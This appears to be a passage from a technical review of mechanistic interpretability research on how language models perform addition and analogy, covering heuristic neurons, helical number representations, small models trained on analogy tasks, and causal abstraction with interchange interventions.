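Only 95 fits all three rules, and no single rule is enough to identify it. If these were the only candidates, the model would give 95 a probability of about 0.71. If each rule added only 0.5, that probability would fall to about 0.35, and a small disturbance elsewhere in the model could produce a wrong answer.

### Disabling the rules

To test whether the rules cause the answers, the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. They compared accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not, using only problems the model had solved. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that fit, and usually fell less on the others. The researchers say it did not fall further because neurons fail to respond to some problems that fit their rule, and because several rules support each answer.

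In a second experiment, they used each problem's numbers and correct answer to work out which rules should apply, then disabled the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons matched to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. These results are much better evidence for heuristics than the classification, because the labels predicted which neurons each problem needed.

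When the researchers compared 50 solved problems with 50 failed ones, the failed problems had more applicable neurons on average. This is surprising, because a model that relies on a collection of rules might be expected to fail where no rule applies. The neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the failed problems, as in the example where each rule adds only 0.5. This small difference may explain only some of the errors.

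### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion, although two of their three models were the same. They found that the models represent a number a with a combination of these quantities:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle that takes T steps to complete, so the position on the circle with T = 10 depends only on the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a generalized helix.

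They propose that the models add numbers by rotating around these circles, a method called the Clock algorithm. On the ten-step circle, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, or five steps, so the answer ends in 5. On the hundred-step circle, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

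To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave a model a problem with the wrong first number, then patched in an activation for the right number, rebuilt from the nine helix quantities. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21. Patching in the complete activation raised it by up to 8.34, and patching in a standard nine-dimensional summary of the activation raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of the information about the number that the model uses.

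They also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Identifying this step would best distinguish true rotation from a set of narrower rules with similar results.

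### A rough path and an exact path

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for the model's MLPs from units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features affect one another.

The researchers found two parallel paths. One uses approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits. In that path, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match what they had traced.

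The feature for 6 and 9 is as narrow as any rule in Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue, but the model uses it for much more than explicit sums. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

The traced paths describe the substitute, so they are hypotheses about Claude itself until an intervention like this one confirms them. The researchers also say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

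### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts partly describe one computation at different levels. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Patching the result of "6 + 8 =" into a different question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Patching from a month question into an addition problem usually made it give the expected sum or that sum plus 100, such as 14 or 114.

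Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform much of this computation for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that match circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps.

In questions about times and dates, one neuron in the five-step group responds when the starting value is a multiple of 5 and the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. By itself, this neuron looks like a heuristic, but the group as a whole performs addition with remainders. Each neuron responds only to certain cases and adds a vector, and the total of these vectors points to the sum's correct position on the five-step circle.

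The groups also support one another, like the rules in the table. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the two neurons that handle whether a sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's summary of its own study, suggests that large circles are too imprecise to separate numbers such as 16, 17 and 18. A circle for odd and even would help to tell them apart.

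Researchers still disagree about the role of the circular representations. Nikankin and colleagues argue that they are only one part of a broader mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm may be one method among several. The helix also fits other tasks less well. For multiplication by 1.5, it raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the standard nine-dimensional summary. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circular signals ten times stronger than normal to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other information also matters.

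These studies show that "heuristic" and "algorithm" can both describe the same mechanism, since heuristics are usually parts that an algorithm can combine. The addition method taught in schools relies on a memorized table of single-digit sums, and each entry is as narrow as the feature for 6 and 9. The method is still an algorithm because the entries cover every pair of digits and a fixed procedure combines them.

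Researchers therefore can't rule out a systematic mechanism just by finding narrow neurons, or confirm one just by finding a formula that fits the model's activations. They also need to know whether the parts cover all the cases and whether the model combines them in the same way each time. This is easier to check in a small model built for the purpose. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained one to add six-digit numbers and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model reused the addition circuits for both addition and subtraction.

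### What to look for in analogy problems

A collection of heuristics for letter strings might include one group of neurons that makes a longer answer more likely when the source string grows, and another that makes m more likely after l because m follows l in the ordinary alphabet. The heuristic hypothesis leads to four predictions about a model's parts and errors, but results from arithmetic weaken some of them.

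If a model uses a collection of heuristics, many of its parts should be active only for certain relations, items or formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested the prediction about formats in arithmetic by giving Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Many of the most important neurons in the late layers were the same in all three formats. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and disabling the other late MLP neurons preserved nearly all the performance. A part that works in several formats may therefore still be a heuristic, because it can be limited to certain numbers.

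Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that a model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This fixed more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come mostly from different activation states of the same circuit. But the copied activations probably contained the answer that the successful run had already computed, so the original fault could lie in earlier parts that handle only one format. They did not study attention heads, and they cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues in which the heads that carry numbers in simple sums were not enough for word problems or code.

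A second prediction is that different tasks use mostly different parts of the model. Nikankin and colleagues compared the neurons important for different operations. Of the neurons important for at least one of two operations, an average of 54% were important for both. The researchers call this overlap relatively low. But because the sets were the same size, it means that two operations shared about 70% of their important neurons, compared with about 1.5% for neurons chosen at random. Some of the shared neurons may do general work, such as recognizing numbers. Even so, if the model does use a collection of heuristics for each operation, those collections can share many neurons.

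Little overlap between circuits would not be decisive either, because *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) points to evidence that different circuits can implement the same behaviour. The weak correlations between the heads Yang and colleagues found for verbal analogies and for other tasks therefore only modestly support separate heuristics. There is also evidence of a shared circuit for continuing sequences, a task close to letter-string analogies. According to Blackwell, in *Understanding Circuits in Large Language Models*, Lan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B each use one small circuit to continue sequences of digits, number words and months.

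The hypothesis also predicts errors where no rule applies, and the arithmetic results suggest that others will occur where the right rules apply too weakly. In the second case, a wrong answer should often fit several of the active rules, as 94 and 105 do in the table. Claude 3.5 tends to make only one of two required changes to a letter string, which fits this description. However, a systematic solver that lost track of one change would make the same mistake, so researchers would need to show that the relevant neurons were less active on those problems.

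Ablations should provide the clearest evidence, because disabling the neurons for one rule should damage the problems that depend on it and spare others. The comparison has to be between problems that share a relation, because even in a systematic model, disabling the part that represents "successor" would harm all successor problems and leave opposites alone. Suppose an ablation stopped a model from changing i j k l to i j k m, but the model could still change "cold cool warm" to "cold cool hot" and find successors in a shuffled alphabet. This would suggest a rule tied to the ordinary alphabet. A single result like this could still reflect damage to the model's representation of the alphabet, which a systematic solver needs too. Finding many separate rules of this kind that together accounted for most of the model's answers would be strong evidence for a collection of heuristics.

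No published study seems to have tested these predictions on analogy problems by sorting a model's parts according to the rule each one follows. This method is harder to apply to analogies than to addition. An addition problem has only two numbers, so a researcher can plot a neuron's activity on every problem in one grid. But analogy problems vary in their relation, items, length and format, and nobody has a complete list of the rules a model might use to solve them.

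## Models trained from scratch on analogy tasks

Researchers rarely know everything in a pretrained model's training data, but they can train a small model on data they generate themselves. If that model completes an analogy they withheld, it cannot have recalled the answer. They can also examine the model at many points during training to see what changes when it starts to solve analogies. However, a small model trained on artificial facts may work differently from a large one trained on ordinary text.

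### Two sets with the same relations

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds its task from two sets of entities. Every ordered pair of entities in the first set has an arbitrary label as its relation. Each entity in the first set has one counterpart in the second, and the counterparts have the same relations to one another. A special symbol, f, stands for the mapping from the first set to the second.

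Suppose the first set is p, q and r, their counterparts are x, y and z, and the relations are numbers. The model has to predict the last item of each fact.

| Kind of fact | Training examples | Withheld example |
|---|---|---|
| One relation | p 17 q, q 42 r, p 58 r, x 17 y, y 42 z, x 58 z | none |
| Two relations in a row (composition) | p 17 42 r | x 17 42 z |
| Analogy | p f x, q f y | r f z |

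The training data never pairs r with z. The model can infer the match only because r has the same place among the relations of the first set as z has among those of the second.

The default experiment used 20 entities, 10,000 relation labels and a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The researchers withheld 10% of the compositions and 10% of the analogies for testing, and averaged the results of three runs. With ten entities in each set, there are only ten analogies, so the default analogy results rest on a single test item per run. But the models also learned to solve analogies in a larger version with 100 entities.

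### When the ability appears

In a version with ten entities, the model first memorized the training facts, then learned to answer withheld compositions, and only later solved withheld analogies. With more entities, it took much longer to solve the analogies but still learned composition soon after memorizing the facts.

The two abilities also responded differently to changes in the training data. Withholding more examples of one had little effect on the other. When the researchers removed some single-relation facts, composition held up well, but analogy declined and eventually failed. Analogy also got steadily worse as they replaced more of the second set's relations with random ones, so that the two sets no longer matched exactly.

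The model's ability to solve analogies depended heavily on the number of relation labels. With 100 labels, it never learned to solve them. With 1,000, it learned but then gradually lost the ability, while still fitting its training data. Minegishi and colleagues say the model failed with 100 labels because a model needs diverse relations to tell entities apart.

The model's failure suggests that it relied on distinctive labels and did not fully compare the two structures. Ten entities form 90 ordered pairs. With 10,000 labels, a pair has less than a 1% chance of sharing its label with another pair in the same set, so each label almost uniquely links a pair to its counterpart. With 100 labels, more than half the pairs would share a label with another pair. Comparing the whole pattern of relations would still be enough to match every entity, because each one would almost certainly have a different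 combination of nine outgoing labels. A different training setup might have helped the model, however.

Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step, made the model learn analogy sooner at values of 0.01 and 0.1. At a value of 1, the model still learned composition but not analogy. Increasing model size helped only up to a point. Models with vectors of 64 numbers almost never solved analogies, those with 128 or 256 did so more often, and those with 512 did worse again.

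Models with more layers also did worse at first, but the researchers had trained every model with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When they tried other rates, the deeper models did well. The researchers therefore warn that the poor results may come from the optimization settings rather than a limit of deeper models. The same could be true of the widest models.

### Measuring alignment

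To see what changed inside the model, Minegishi and colleagues compared the vectors it had learned for the entities. They measured how close the counterparts were with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over the pairs of counterparts i and j

Here hᵢ is the vector for entity i. The energy is low when counterparts are close together. The table shows the energy for invented two-dimensional vectors, counting each pair once, with p at (0, 0), q at (2, 0) and r at (0, 2). Each cell gives the counterpart's position and its squared distance.

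| Pair | Before alignment | Same offset for every pair | Different offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and x | (4, 3): 25 | (1, 1): 2 | (1, 0): 1 |
| q and y | (−1, 4): 25 | (3, 1): 2 | (2, 1): 1 |
| r and z | (3, −2): 25 | (1, 3): 2 | (−1, 2): 1 |
| Energy | 75 | 6 | 3 |

In the third column, the vector from each entity to its counterpart is (1, 1). A model that learned this offset from p and q could add it to r and get (1, 3), which is z. This is the same arithmetic as in king − man + woman, except that the symbol f supplies the offset.

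The last column has even lower energy, but no single offset takes every entity to its counterpart. Low energy therefore shows only that counterparts are close, and the model may still be unable to get from one to the other by addition. Energy also depends on the size of the vectors, so doubling them all would quadruple it. The researchers note that energy can rise slightly late in training because the vectors grow, even when performance is stable.

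They therefore made two further measurements. One was how much attention the model paid to the entity when processing f, because it has to bring the two together before it can add them. The other was how closely the vector for f pointed in the direction from the entity to its counterpart:

cos(h′ₜ − hₛ, h_f)

Here, hₛ is the vector for the entity, h_f is the vector for f, and h′ₜ is the vector the model uses to score the counterpart as a possible answer.

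During training, the energy fell substantially before the model began to solve withheld analogies. Attention to the entity also tended to rise before that point, while the cosine rose together with accuracy. In the run with 1,000 labels, the energy rose again as the model lost the ability to solve withheld analogies. These results fit an account in which training first places the two sets in matching arrangements, and the model then moves from one to the other by adding f.

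The evidence is mostly correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, they did not disrupt the alignment in a trained model to check whether the model could still complete compositions but not analogies. The cosine is also only partly independent evidence, because a model this small has few ways to turn the vectors for r and f into a high score for z, and the simplest is to add them.

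### Whether a shared offset is structure mapping

A single offset that works for every entity is much more uniform than a collection of entity-specific rules, and it represents the mapping separately from the items. But the model does not need to assign roles or compare relations when it answers. It adds two vectors and chooses the entity that best fits the result. Any comparison of the two structures took place during training, when entities that appeared with the same labels acquired similar vectors.

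There is some evidence that adding the offset f changes which set a vector belongs to while leaving its relations largely intact. The researchers trained a probe to predict from two entities' vectors whether they had a particular relation, and it was correct 81.1% of the time. As training went on, their measure of how much the direction of f affected the probe's calculation fell from 0.624 to 0.108. The probe was imperfect, though, so it may have missed some changes to the relations.

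Real analogies do not come with a symbol like f that marks the mapping. Another version of the task left out f. The model saw three entities from the first set and two from the second, and had to supply the missing counterpart. It could still learn this task, but its accuracy levelled off at a lower value. The offset measurements come from the version with f, so they do not explain how the model found the mapping without it.

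### Shared properties and similar representations

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) defined analogy differently, as the inference that if two things share some properties and one has a further property, the other probably has it too. In their example, a model learns that a pika has feathers, a finch has feathers and a pika is a bird, and is then tested on whether it concludes that a finch is a bird. Pikas are actually mammals, but the researchers wanted to measure only whether the property transferred.

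They proved when this transfer happens in a simplified transformer with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. The entities' input vectors start at right angles to each other, so no two entities resemble each other. Training first adjusts the attention layer, including a matrix V that turns each input vector into an internal feature, and then adjusts the linear layer. The proofs also assume very long vectors, small initial weights and small training steps.

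The main theorem concerns a model that learns all three kinds of fact together. If the facts about shared properties are frequent enough, then with high probability the model fits its training data and makes every withheld inference correctly. The features of the two entities also become almost parallel:

cos(V·finch, V·pika) ≈ 1

A simplified picture explains why. Each time the model learns that something has feathers, training pushes its feature in a "feather" direction. Learning that a pika is a bird pushes the pika's feature in a "bird" direction. If the feather facts appear κ times as often as the bird fact, the finch's feature is roughly κ × feather and the pika's is κ × feather + bird. When the two directions are at right angles, the cosine between these features is

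κ / √(κ² + 1)

This is 0.71 when κ = 1 and 0.95 when κ = 3. Once the two features are similar, whatever the linear layer learns about the pika also applies to the finch.

The order of training matters too. If the model first learns that a finch and a pika both have feathers, and only later that a pika is a bird, the property transfers. If it instead first learns that a finch has feathers and a pika is a bird, and only later that a pika has feathers, the two features point in unrelated directions and the model does no better than chance, even though it has seen the same facts.

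That failure follows partly from the assumptions, because Xu and colleagues kept V fixed in the later phase. They also trained GPT-2 on similar data, with all its layers learning together. The table compares both models' results with the simplified picture for κ = 3.

| Order of training | Similarity expected | Similarity, one layer | Success, one layer | Similarity, GPT-2 | Success, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
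| All facts together | 0.95 | 0.92 | 100% | 0.995 | 100% |
| Both feather facts first | 1 | 0.97 | 100% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Pika's feather fact last | 0 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.43 | 0.7% |

GPT-2 failed in the last row even though all its layers could change, which is good evidence that the effect of order is not just a product of the simplified model. Its similarity of 0.43 also shows that moderate similarity may not be enough for a property to transfer.

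The researchers then fine-tuned three pretrained models on everyday facts, for example that people rest on chairs and sofas and that a sofa is furniture. The models had to identify the category a chair belongs to.

| Model | All facts together | Shared properties first | Shared property completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

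The last order was again the worst, but the other results are harder to interpret. These models had presumably learned that chairs are furniture before the experiment, so the design loses its main advantage. Similarity also predicted success less accurately. Llama succeeded less often when it learned all the facts together than when it learned the shared properties first, even though its features were slightly more similar (0.82 versus 0.80). In Qwen-3-8B, ordinary similarity scores did not clearly separate the three orders, and the expected pattern appeared only when the researchers limited the comparison to the top 20% of MLP activations at certain tokens.

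This mechanism has no equivalent of Gentner's systematicity principle, the preference for connected relations. When the finch and the pika have nearly the same feature, the mechanism does not select which other properties should carry over. Xu and colleagues argue that their definition also covers four-term analogies, because one can treat each pair of words as a single entity. A model would then need to represent each pair's relation before it could detect the resemblance between pairs, and their experiments do not test how it would form that representation.

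The paper also treats some two-step reasoning as a kind of analogy. A model that learns that A leads to B and that B leads to C can infer that A leads to C if A and B have similar features, but only if the training data also contain the seemingly trivial fact that B leads to B. GPT-2 made the inference 99.7% of the time with such facts and never without them. This seems to conflict with Minegishi and colleagues' finding that composition and analogy develop separately, but the tasks differ. They trained their model on many examples of composition and named both relations in each question, while this test gave no examples of composition and named only the second relation.

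### Finding the mapping within a prompt

In the experiments so far, the small models stored the facts behind each analogy in their weights, so they would have no aligned vector for an entity introduced after training. But in a letter-string problem, the solver has to find the mapping from the prompt alone. Pretrained models can do this without any change to their weights, as Gemma did when it largely solved Wessel's successor problems after two examples.

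Minegishi and colleagues tested whether alignment also occurs in this situation. They gave Gemma-2 models a prompt in which 1 has relation a to 2 and relation b to 3, while 6 has relation a to 4 and relation b to 7. In the same prompt, they matched 1 with 6 and asked for the match of 3. The 2-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer, 7, a probability of 0.74.

Across the model's later layers, the Dirichlet energy between counterparts fell as the probability of the right answer rose. The same happened in Gemma-2-9B and Llama. With more entities, the probability peaked in later layers. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model aligns the two sets layer by layer, much as the small model aligned them over the course of training.

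However, a model could answer this prompt correctly without comparing the two structures. It could find the only other entity that comes after b, as 3 does, which is 7. It could also choose the last entity listed in the second set, since 3 is the last in the first set. This second rule also works on the published prompts with more entities. Changing the order of the second set's facts would distinguish the second rule from matching relations. Distinguishing the first rule would require a prompt in which the same label appears in more than one place.

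The result also depended on the notation, even though the relations stayed the same. Gemma-2-2B gave 6 a higher probability than 7 when the researchers wrote the relations as r12 and r23 and used f for the mapping. When they removed the markers around the entities, the probability of 7 fell to 0.09. Unfamiliar notation may have made the prompt hard to process.

Gemma-2-9B showed a similar pattern on 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language. The energy between the source pair and the correct pair fell across the layers, and the probability of the correct option then rose. Showing that this convergence is specific to the analogy would also require measuring the distance from the source pair to the wrong options. If all the pairs became more alike, the lower energy would do little to explain why the model chose one of them.

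### Small models that find a pattern in the prompt

Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, trained small transformers to find a pattern within each input. Each pattern has eight positions filled by three variables, such as AABBCCAC. The input contains four versions of one pattern with different digits, for example 33117737, 66227767, 99558898 and 99335595. Al-Saeedi and Härmä generated 1,806 patterns and held out 20% for testing, so the model could not have memorized the test patterns.

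The test measured how often the model correctly predicted the last digit of the fourth version. The last variable always appears earlier in the pattern, so the answer is one of the three digits already used in that version. Every model with one layer failed. With two layers, two of the five runs were perfect, two scored between 96% and 98%, and one scored 60%. With three layers, three runs were perfect and the other two scored about 98%.

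The researchers found what they call an abstraction head in the successful models. When the model predicts a digit in a later version, this head attends to the digit in the same position of the first version. For example, when the model predicts the seventh digit of 66227767, the head attends to the seventh digit of 33117737, which is 3.

The head could find that position without abstraction by looking back a fixed number of places, since every version is the same length. The abstract step comes next, when the model has to turn the 3 into a 6. It could do this by using the fact that the first version also begins with 3 and the second version has 6 in the same place. The attention maps do not show how the model does this, and the researchers did not disable the head to test whether the model needed it. When they put the digits for each version at the start of the input, every two-layer run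 eventually reached perfect accuracy, but some of those runs had no such head.

The test patterns were new but used the same digits as the training patterns, so a model could have learned rules that apply to any pattern but only to the digits 1 to 9. To test for a fully general mechanism, researchers also have to use symbols that the model has not seen in this role.

### A transformer programmed by hand

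Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) included such a test in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. To study mechanism, they also wrote a symbolic program and converted it directly into a transformer's weights, so the network needed no training and they knew what every connection did.

In one of their problems, B C V D E becomes D E V B C, and the task is to change F G V J K L in the same way. The answer is J K L V F G. The groups on either side of V swap places, but one group now has three symbols instead of two, so a rule that copied symbols from fixed positions would fail.

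The program first labels every symbol with the part of the problem it belongs to and the slot it fills, so B, C, F and G all get the label for the first slot. It then writes the answer one symbol at a time. If the current slot has more symbols, it copies the next one, as an ordinary induction head would. Otherwise, it checks which slot came next in the example's answer and starts copying the new contents of that slot.

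The network stores each label in a separate part of a symbol's vector. It uses queries and keys to find the symbol with the required labels, then uses the value vector to write new information. This meets the definition of a systematic mechanism almost exactly, since each part of the vector is a role and the symbols can be anything.

The researchers compared this network with transformers that they trained on about 280,000 problems of the same kind. The training problems had one, two or four slots, each with one, two or four symbols. The table shows two of the transformers.

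| Test | Programmed network | Trained transformer | Trained transformer without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar symbols and sizes | 100% | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Unfamiliar symbols | 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Seven symbols per slot | 100% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Seven slots | 100% | 22.5% | 33.5% |

The figures in the first row come from slightly different sets of problems, but the contrast in the second row is too large for that to matter. The trained models had seen the "unfamiliar" symbols only in very simple problems that required repeating one symbol. They could produce these symbols but could not use them to fill slots. Their method was therefore tied to the familiar symbols, which was not apparent from their nearly perfect accuracy on new problems with those symbols.

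Pretraining seems to reduce this dependence. Given five examples in lower-case letters, GPT-4 scored 95% on lower-case problems and 85% on upper-case ones. GPT-4 had seen upper-case letters throughout its training, so the comparison with the small models is only approximate.

The programmed network refutes the claim that transformers cannot do abstract symbol processing, although it is not quite an ordinary transformer. Each attention head attends to exactly one position, and after each layer the network resets every label to a single definite value. It also passes all its labels to the next position, whereas an ordinary transformer starts each new position from the token just produced. Smolensky and colleagues stress that they studied what a transformer can compute rather than what it can learn.

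Their program gives researchers specific predictions to test in trained models. For instance, symbols in the same slot should share some component of their activations, whatever the symbols are. But a trained model is unlikely to follow the program step by step. The programmed network uses a separate layer for each of its 29 rules, while the trained transformers in the table had only six layers.

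## Internal tests that could settle the question

Smolensky and colleagues wrote every rule of their network themselves, so they could predict how its output would change if one of its labels changed. Researchers can test a trained model with similar predictions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory behind such tests. A researcher writes each hypothesis as a small program with named variables, picks out the activations that might hold each variable, and checks whether changing those activations has the same effect on the model as changing the variable has on the program.

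### Swapping a variable between two runs

Geiger and colleagues call the small program a causal model. It consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the others. Their main example is close to a minimal analogy problem. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. One causal model for this task has a variable for each pair, recording whether its shapes match, and an output that compares the two variables.

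To connect this model to a neural network, the researcher needs an alignment, which assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable and leaves the remaining neurons unassigned. An interchange intervention then tests the alignment:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on a donor input, such as square, triangle, triangle, triangle, in which the first pair does not match.
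3. Run the base input again, but give the neurons for "first pair matches" the values they had in the donor run.
4. Make the same change in the causal model. Now neither pair matches, so the network should answer "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps that turn out as predicted:

IIA = swaps after which the network and the causal model agree / all swaps tested

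Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, which can be combined into 6,561 pairs of base and donor. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that matched the causal model on all 6,561 pairs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an IIA of 100% means the causal model describes the network exactly, while a lower score measures how closely the model approximates it.

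In a trained network, a single neuron usually contributes to several variables, so whole neurons are the wrong units to swap. Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning a transformation of the activation, usually a rotation, that gathers each variable into its own set of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with one set of coordinates reserved for everything irrelevant to the causal model. In the simplest case the variable occupies one direction, a vector v of length 1, and the swap is

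new activation = base + (v · donor − v · base) v

A perfect alignment score does not guarantee that the model represents a relation separately from its items. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's). The representation of entailment could be split into parts that encoded each word's identity, but the representation of equality could not, so equality is the better example of a relation represented separately from its items.

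### The test applied to a letter string

A systematic causal model for simple letter strings could have three variables: the position that changes (first or last), the direction of the change (successor or predecessor), and the target string. Suppose the source in the base run is a b c d → a b c e and the target is i j k l, so the position is "last", the direction is "successor", and the normal answer is i j k m. The source in the donor run is b c d e → a c d e, so the position is "first" and the direction is "predecessor".

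The donor should have a different target, such as q r s t, with the answer p r s t. If its target were also i j k l, a swap that moved the donor's finished answer would produce the same output as one that moved the relation.

| What the swap moves | Expected answer to i j k l |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | i j k m |
| Position and direction together | h j k l |
| Position only | j j k l |
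| Direction only | i j k k |
| A literal rule, "put a first" | a j k l |
| The donor's finished answer | p r s t |

If the swap transfers only the relation, a model with a systematic mechanism should answer h j k l. A model that always advances the last letter has no relation to swap, so it should still answer i j k m. But it would also get the donor problem wrong, and researchers normally use only problems that the model solves. A more realistic alternative is a model with one routine for advancing the last letter, another for moving the first letter back, and a switch that chooses between them. Changing the switch would also produce h j k l. The partial swaps are more informative here because no setting of the switch gives j j k l.

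The next step is to repeat the test in the alphabet that exchanges b and u. The base source is a u c d → a u c e, and the target is c d e f, which normally gives c d e g. The donor source is u c d e → a c d e. After the swap, a model that applies the relation to the printed alphabet should answer u d e f, because u now comes before c. A routine tied to the ordinary alphabet would give b d e f, and a swap with no effect would leave c d e g. The model must also be able to answer u d e f without any intervention when it is given the donor source and the same target. Otherwise, a failure after the swap might only mean that the model has trouble with the alphabet.

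A donor from another subject would make the test even harder. In "cool warm hot" → "cold warm hot", the first item moves one step down a temperature scale. If swapping in the relation from this problem changed the model's answer from i j k m to h j k l, the model would be using the same representation for letters and temperatures.

Two results would count against a systematic mechanism if the model solved all the problems without intervention: the swap works in the ordinary alphabet but produces b d e f in the altered one, or researchers need a new alignment for every kind of material. Finding no alignment would be weaker evidence, because the search could have missed one. The strongest evidence against the heuristic hypothesis would be a single alignment, fitted on ordinary letters, that gave the predicted answers for altered alphabets, symbols and words, including the partial swaps. Even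 then, one shared representation of the relation could be selecting among many narrow routines in later layers, because the swap shows what the model represents and uses but not how the later layers carry it out.

The choice of swaps also affects interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If half the donors have the same relation as the base, half the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so IIA will be 50% even if swapping never changes the model's answer. Researchers therefore need to report IIA separately for the swaps where the hypotheses predict different answers.

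### The closest published experiment

Wessel patched attention heads in Gemma 2-2B between successor problems, such as a b c → a b d, and predecessor problems, such as b c d → a c d. For the symbolic induction heads, Wessel patched the positions just before the answer letters and scored the effect as the change in logits summed over the first and last letters. The score for the leading symbolic induction head rose from 0.81 with one example to 4.11 with ten. If the two letters contributed equally, a score of 4.11 would mean that the patch changed the odds for each letter about eightfold.

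This experiment is nearly the worked test, but Wessel did not report how often the patched model wrote the complete answer that the other relation predicts. It also used only the ordinary alphabet and one model, Gemma. Gemma solved 17.6% of predecessor problems with two examples and 76.4% with ten, so very few usable pairs remained for prompts with fewer examples. With two examples, it got the unchanged last letter right every time but the changed first letter only 23.6% of the time.

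Function vectors provide related evidence, since adding one can make a model give opposites even when the prompt shows no relation. An interchange intervention is a stricter test because the swap has to replace a different relation already shown in the base prompt. No published study seems to have measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the relation in letter-string or verbal analogies across several kinds of material.

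### Misleading swaps

A swap can change the output as predicted even when the model does not normally use the direction that the researcher swapped. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that simply outputs its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The unit h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so h₃ alone determines it. Suppose the base input is 1 and the donor input is 5. Swapping h₃ gives 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This happens because the two inputs differ in h₁, and the swap transfers that difference to h₂, which is normally inactive.

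Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone. The correct last word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The model finds it using a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to the task, but the researchers used distributed alignment search to look for the signal there and in the model's main activation after that layer. In the table, removing 100% of the preference means the swap made the two names equally likely on average.

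| What they swapped | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the main activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the key later heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
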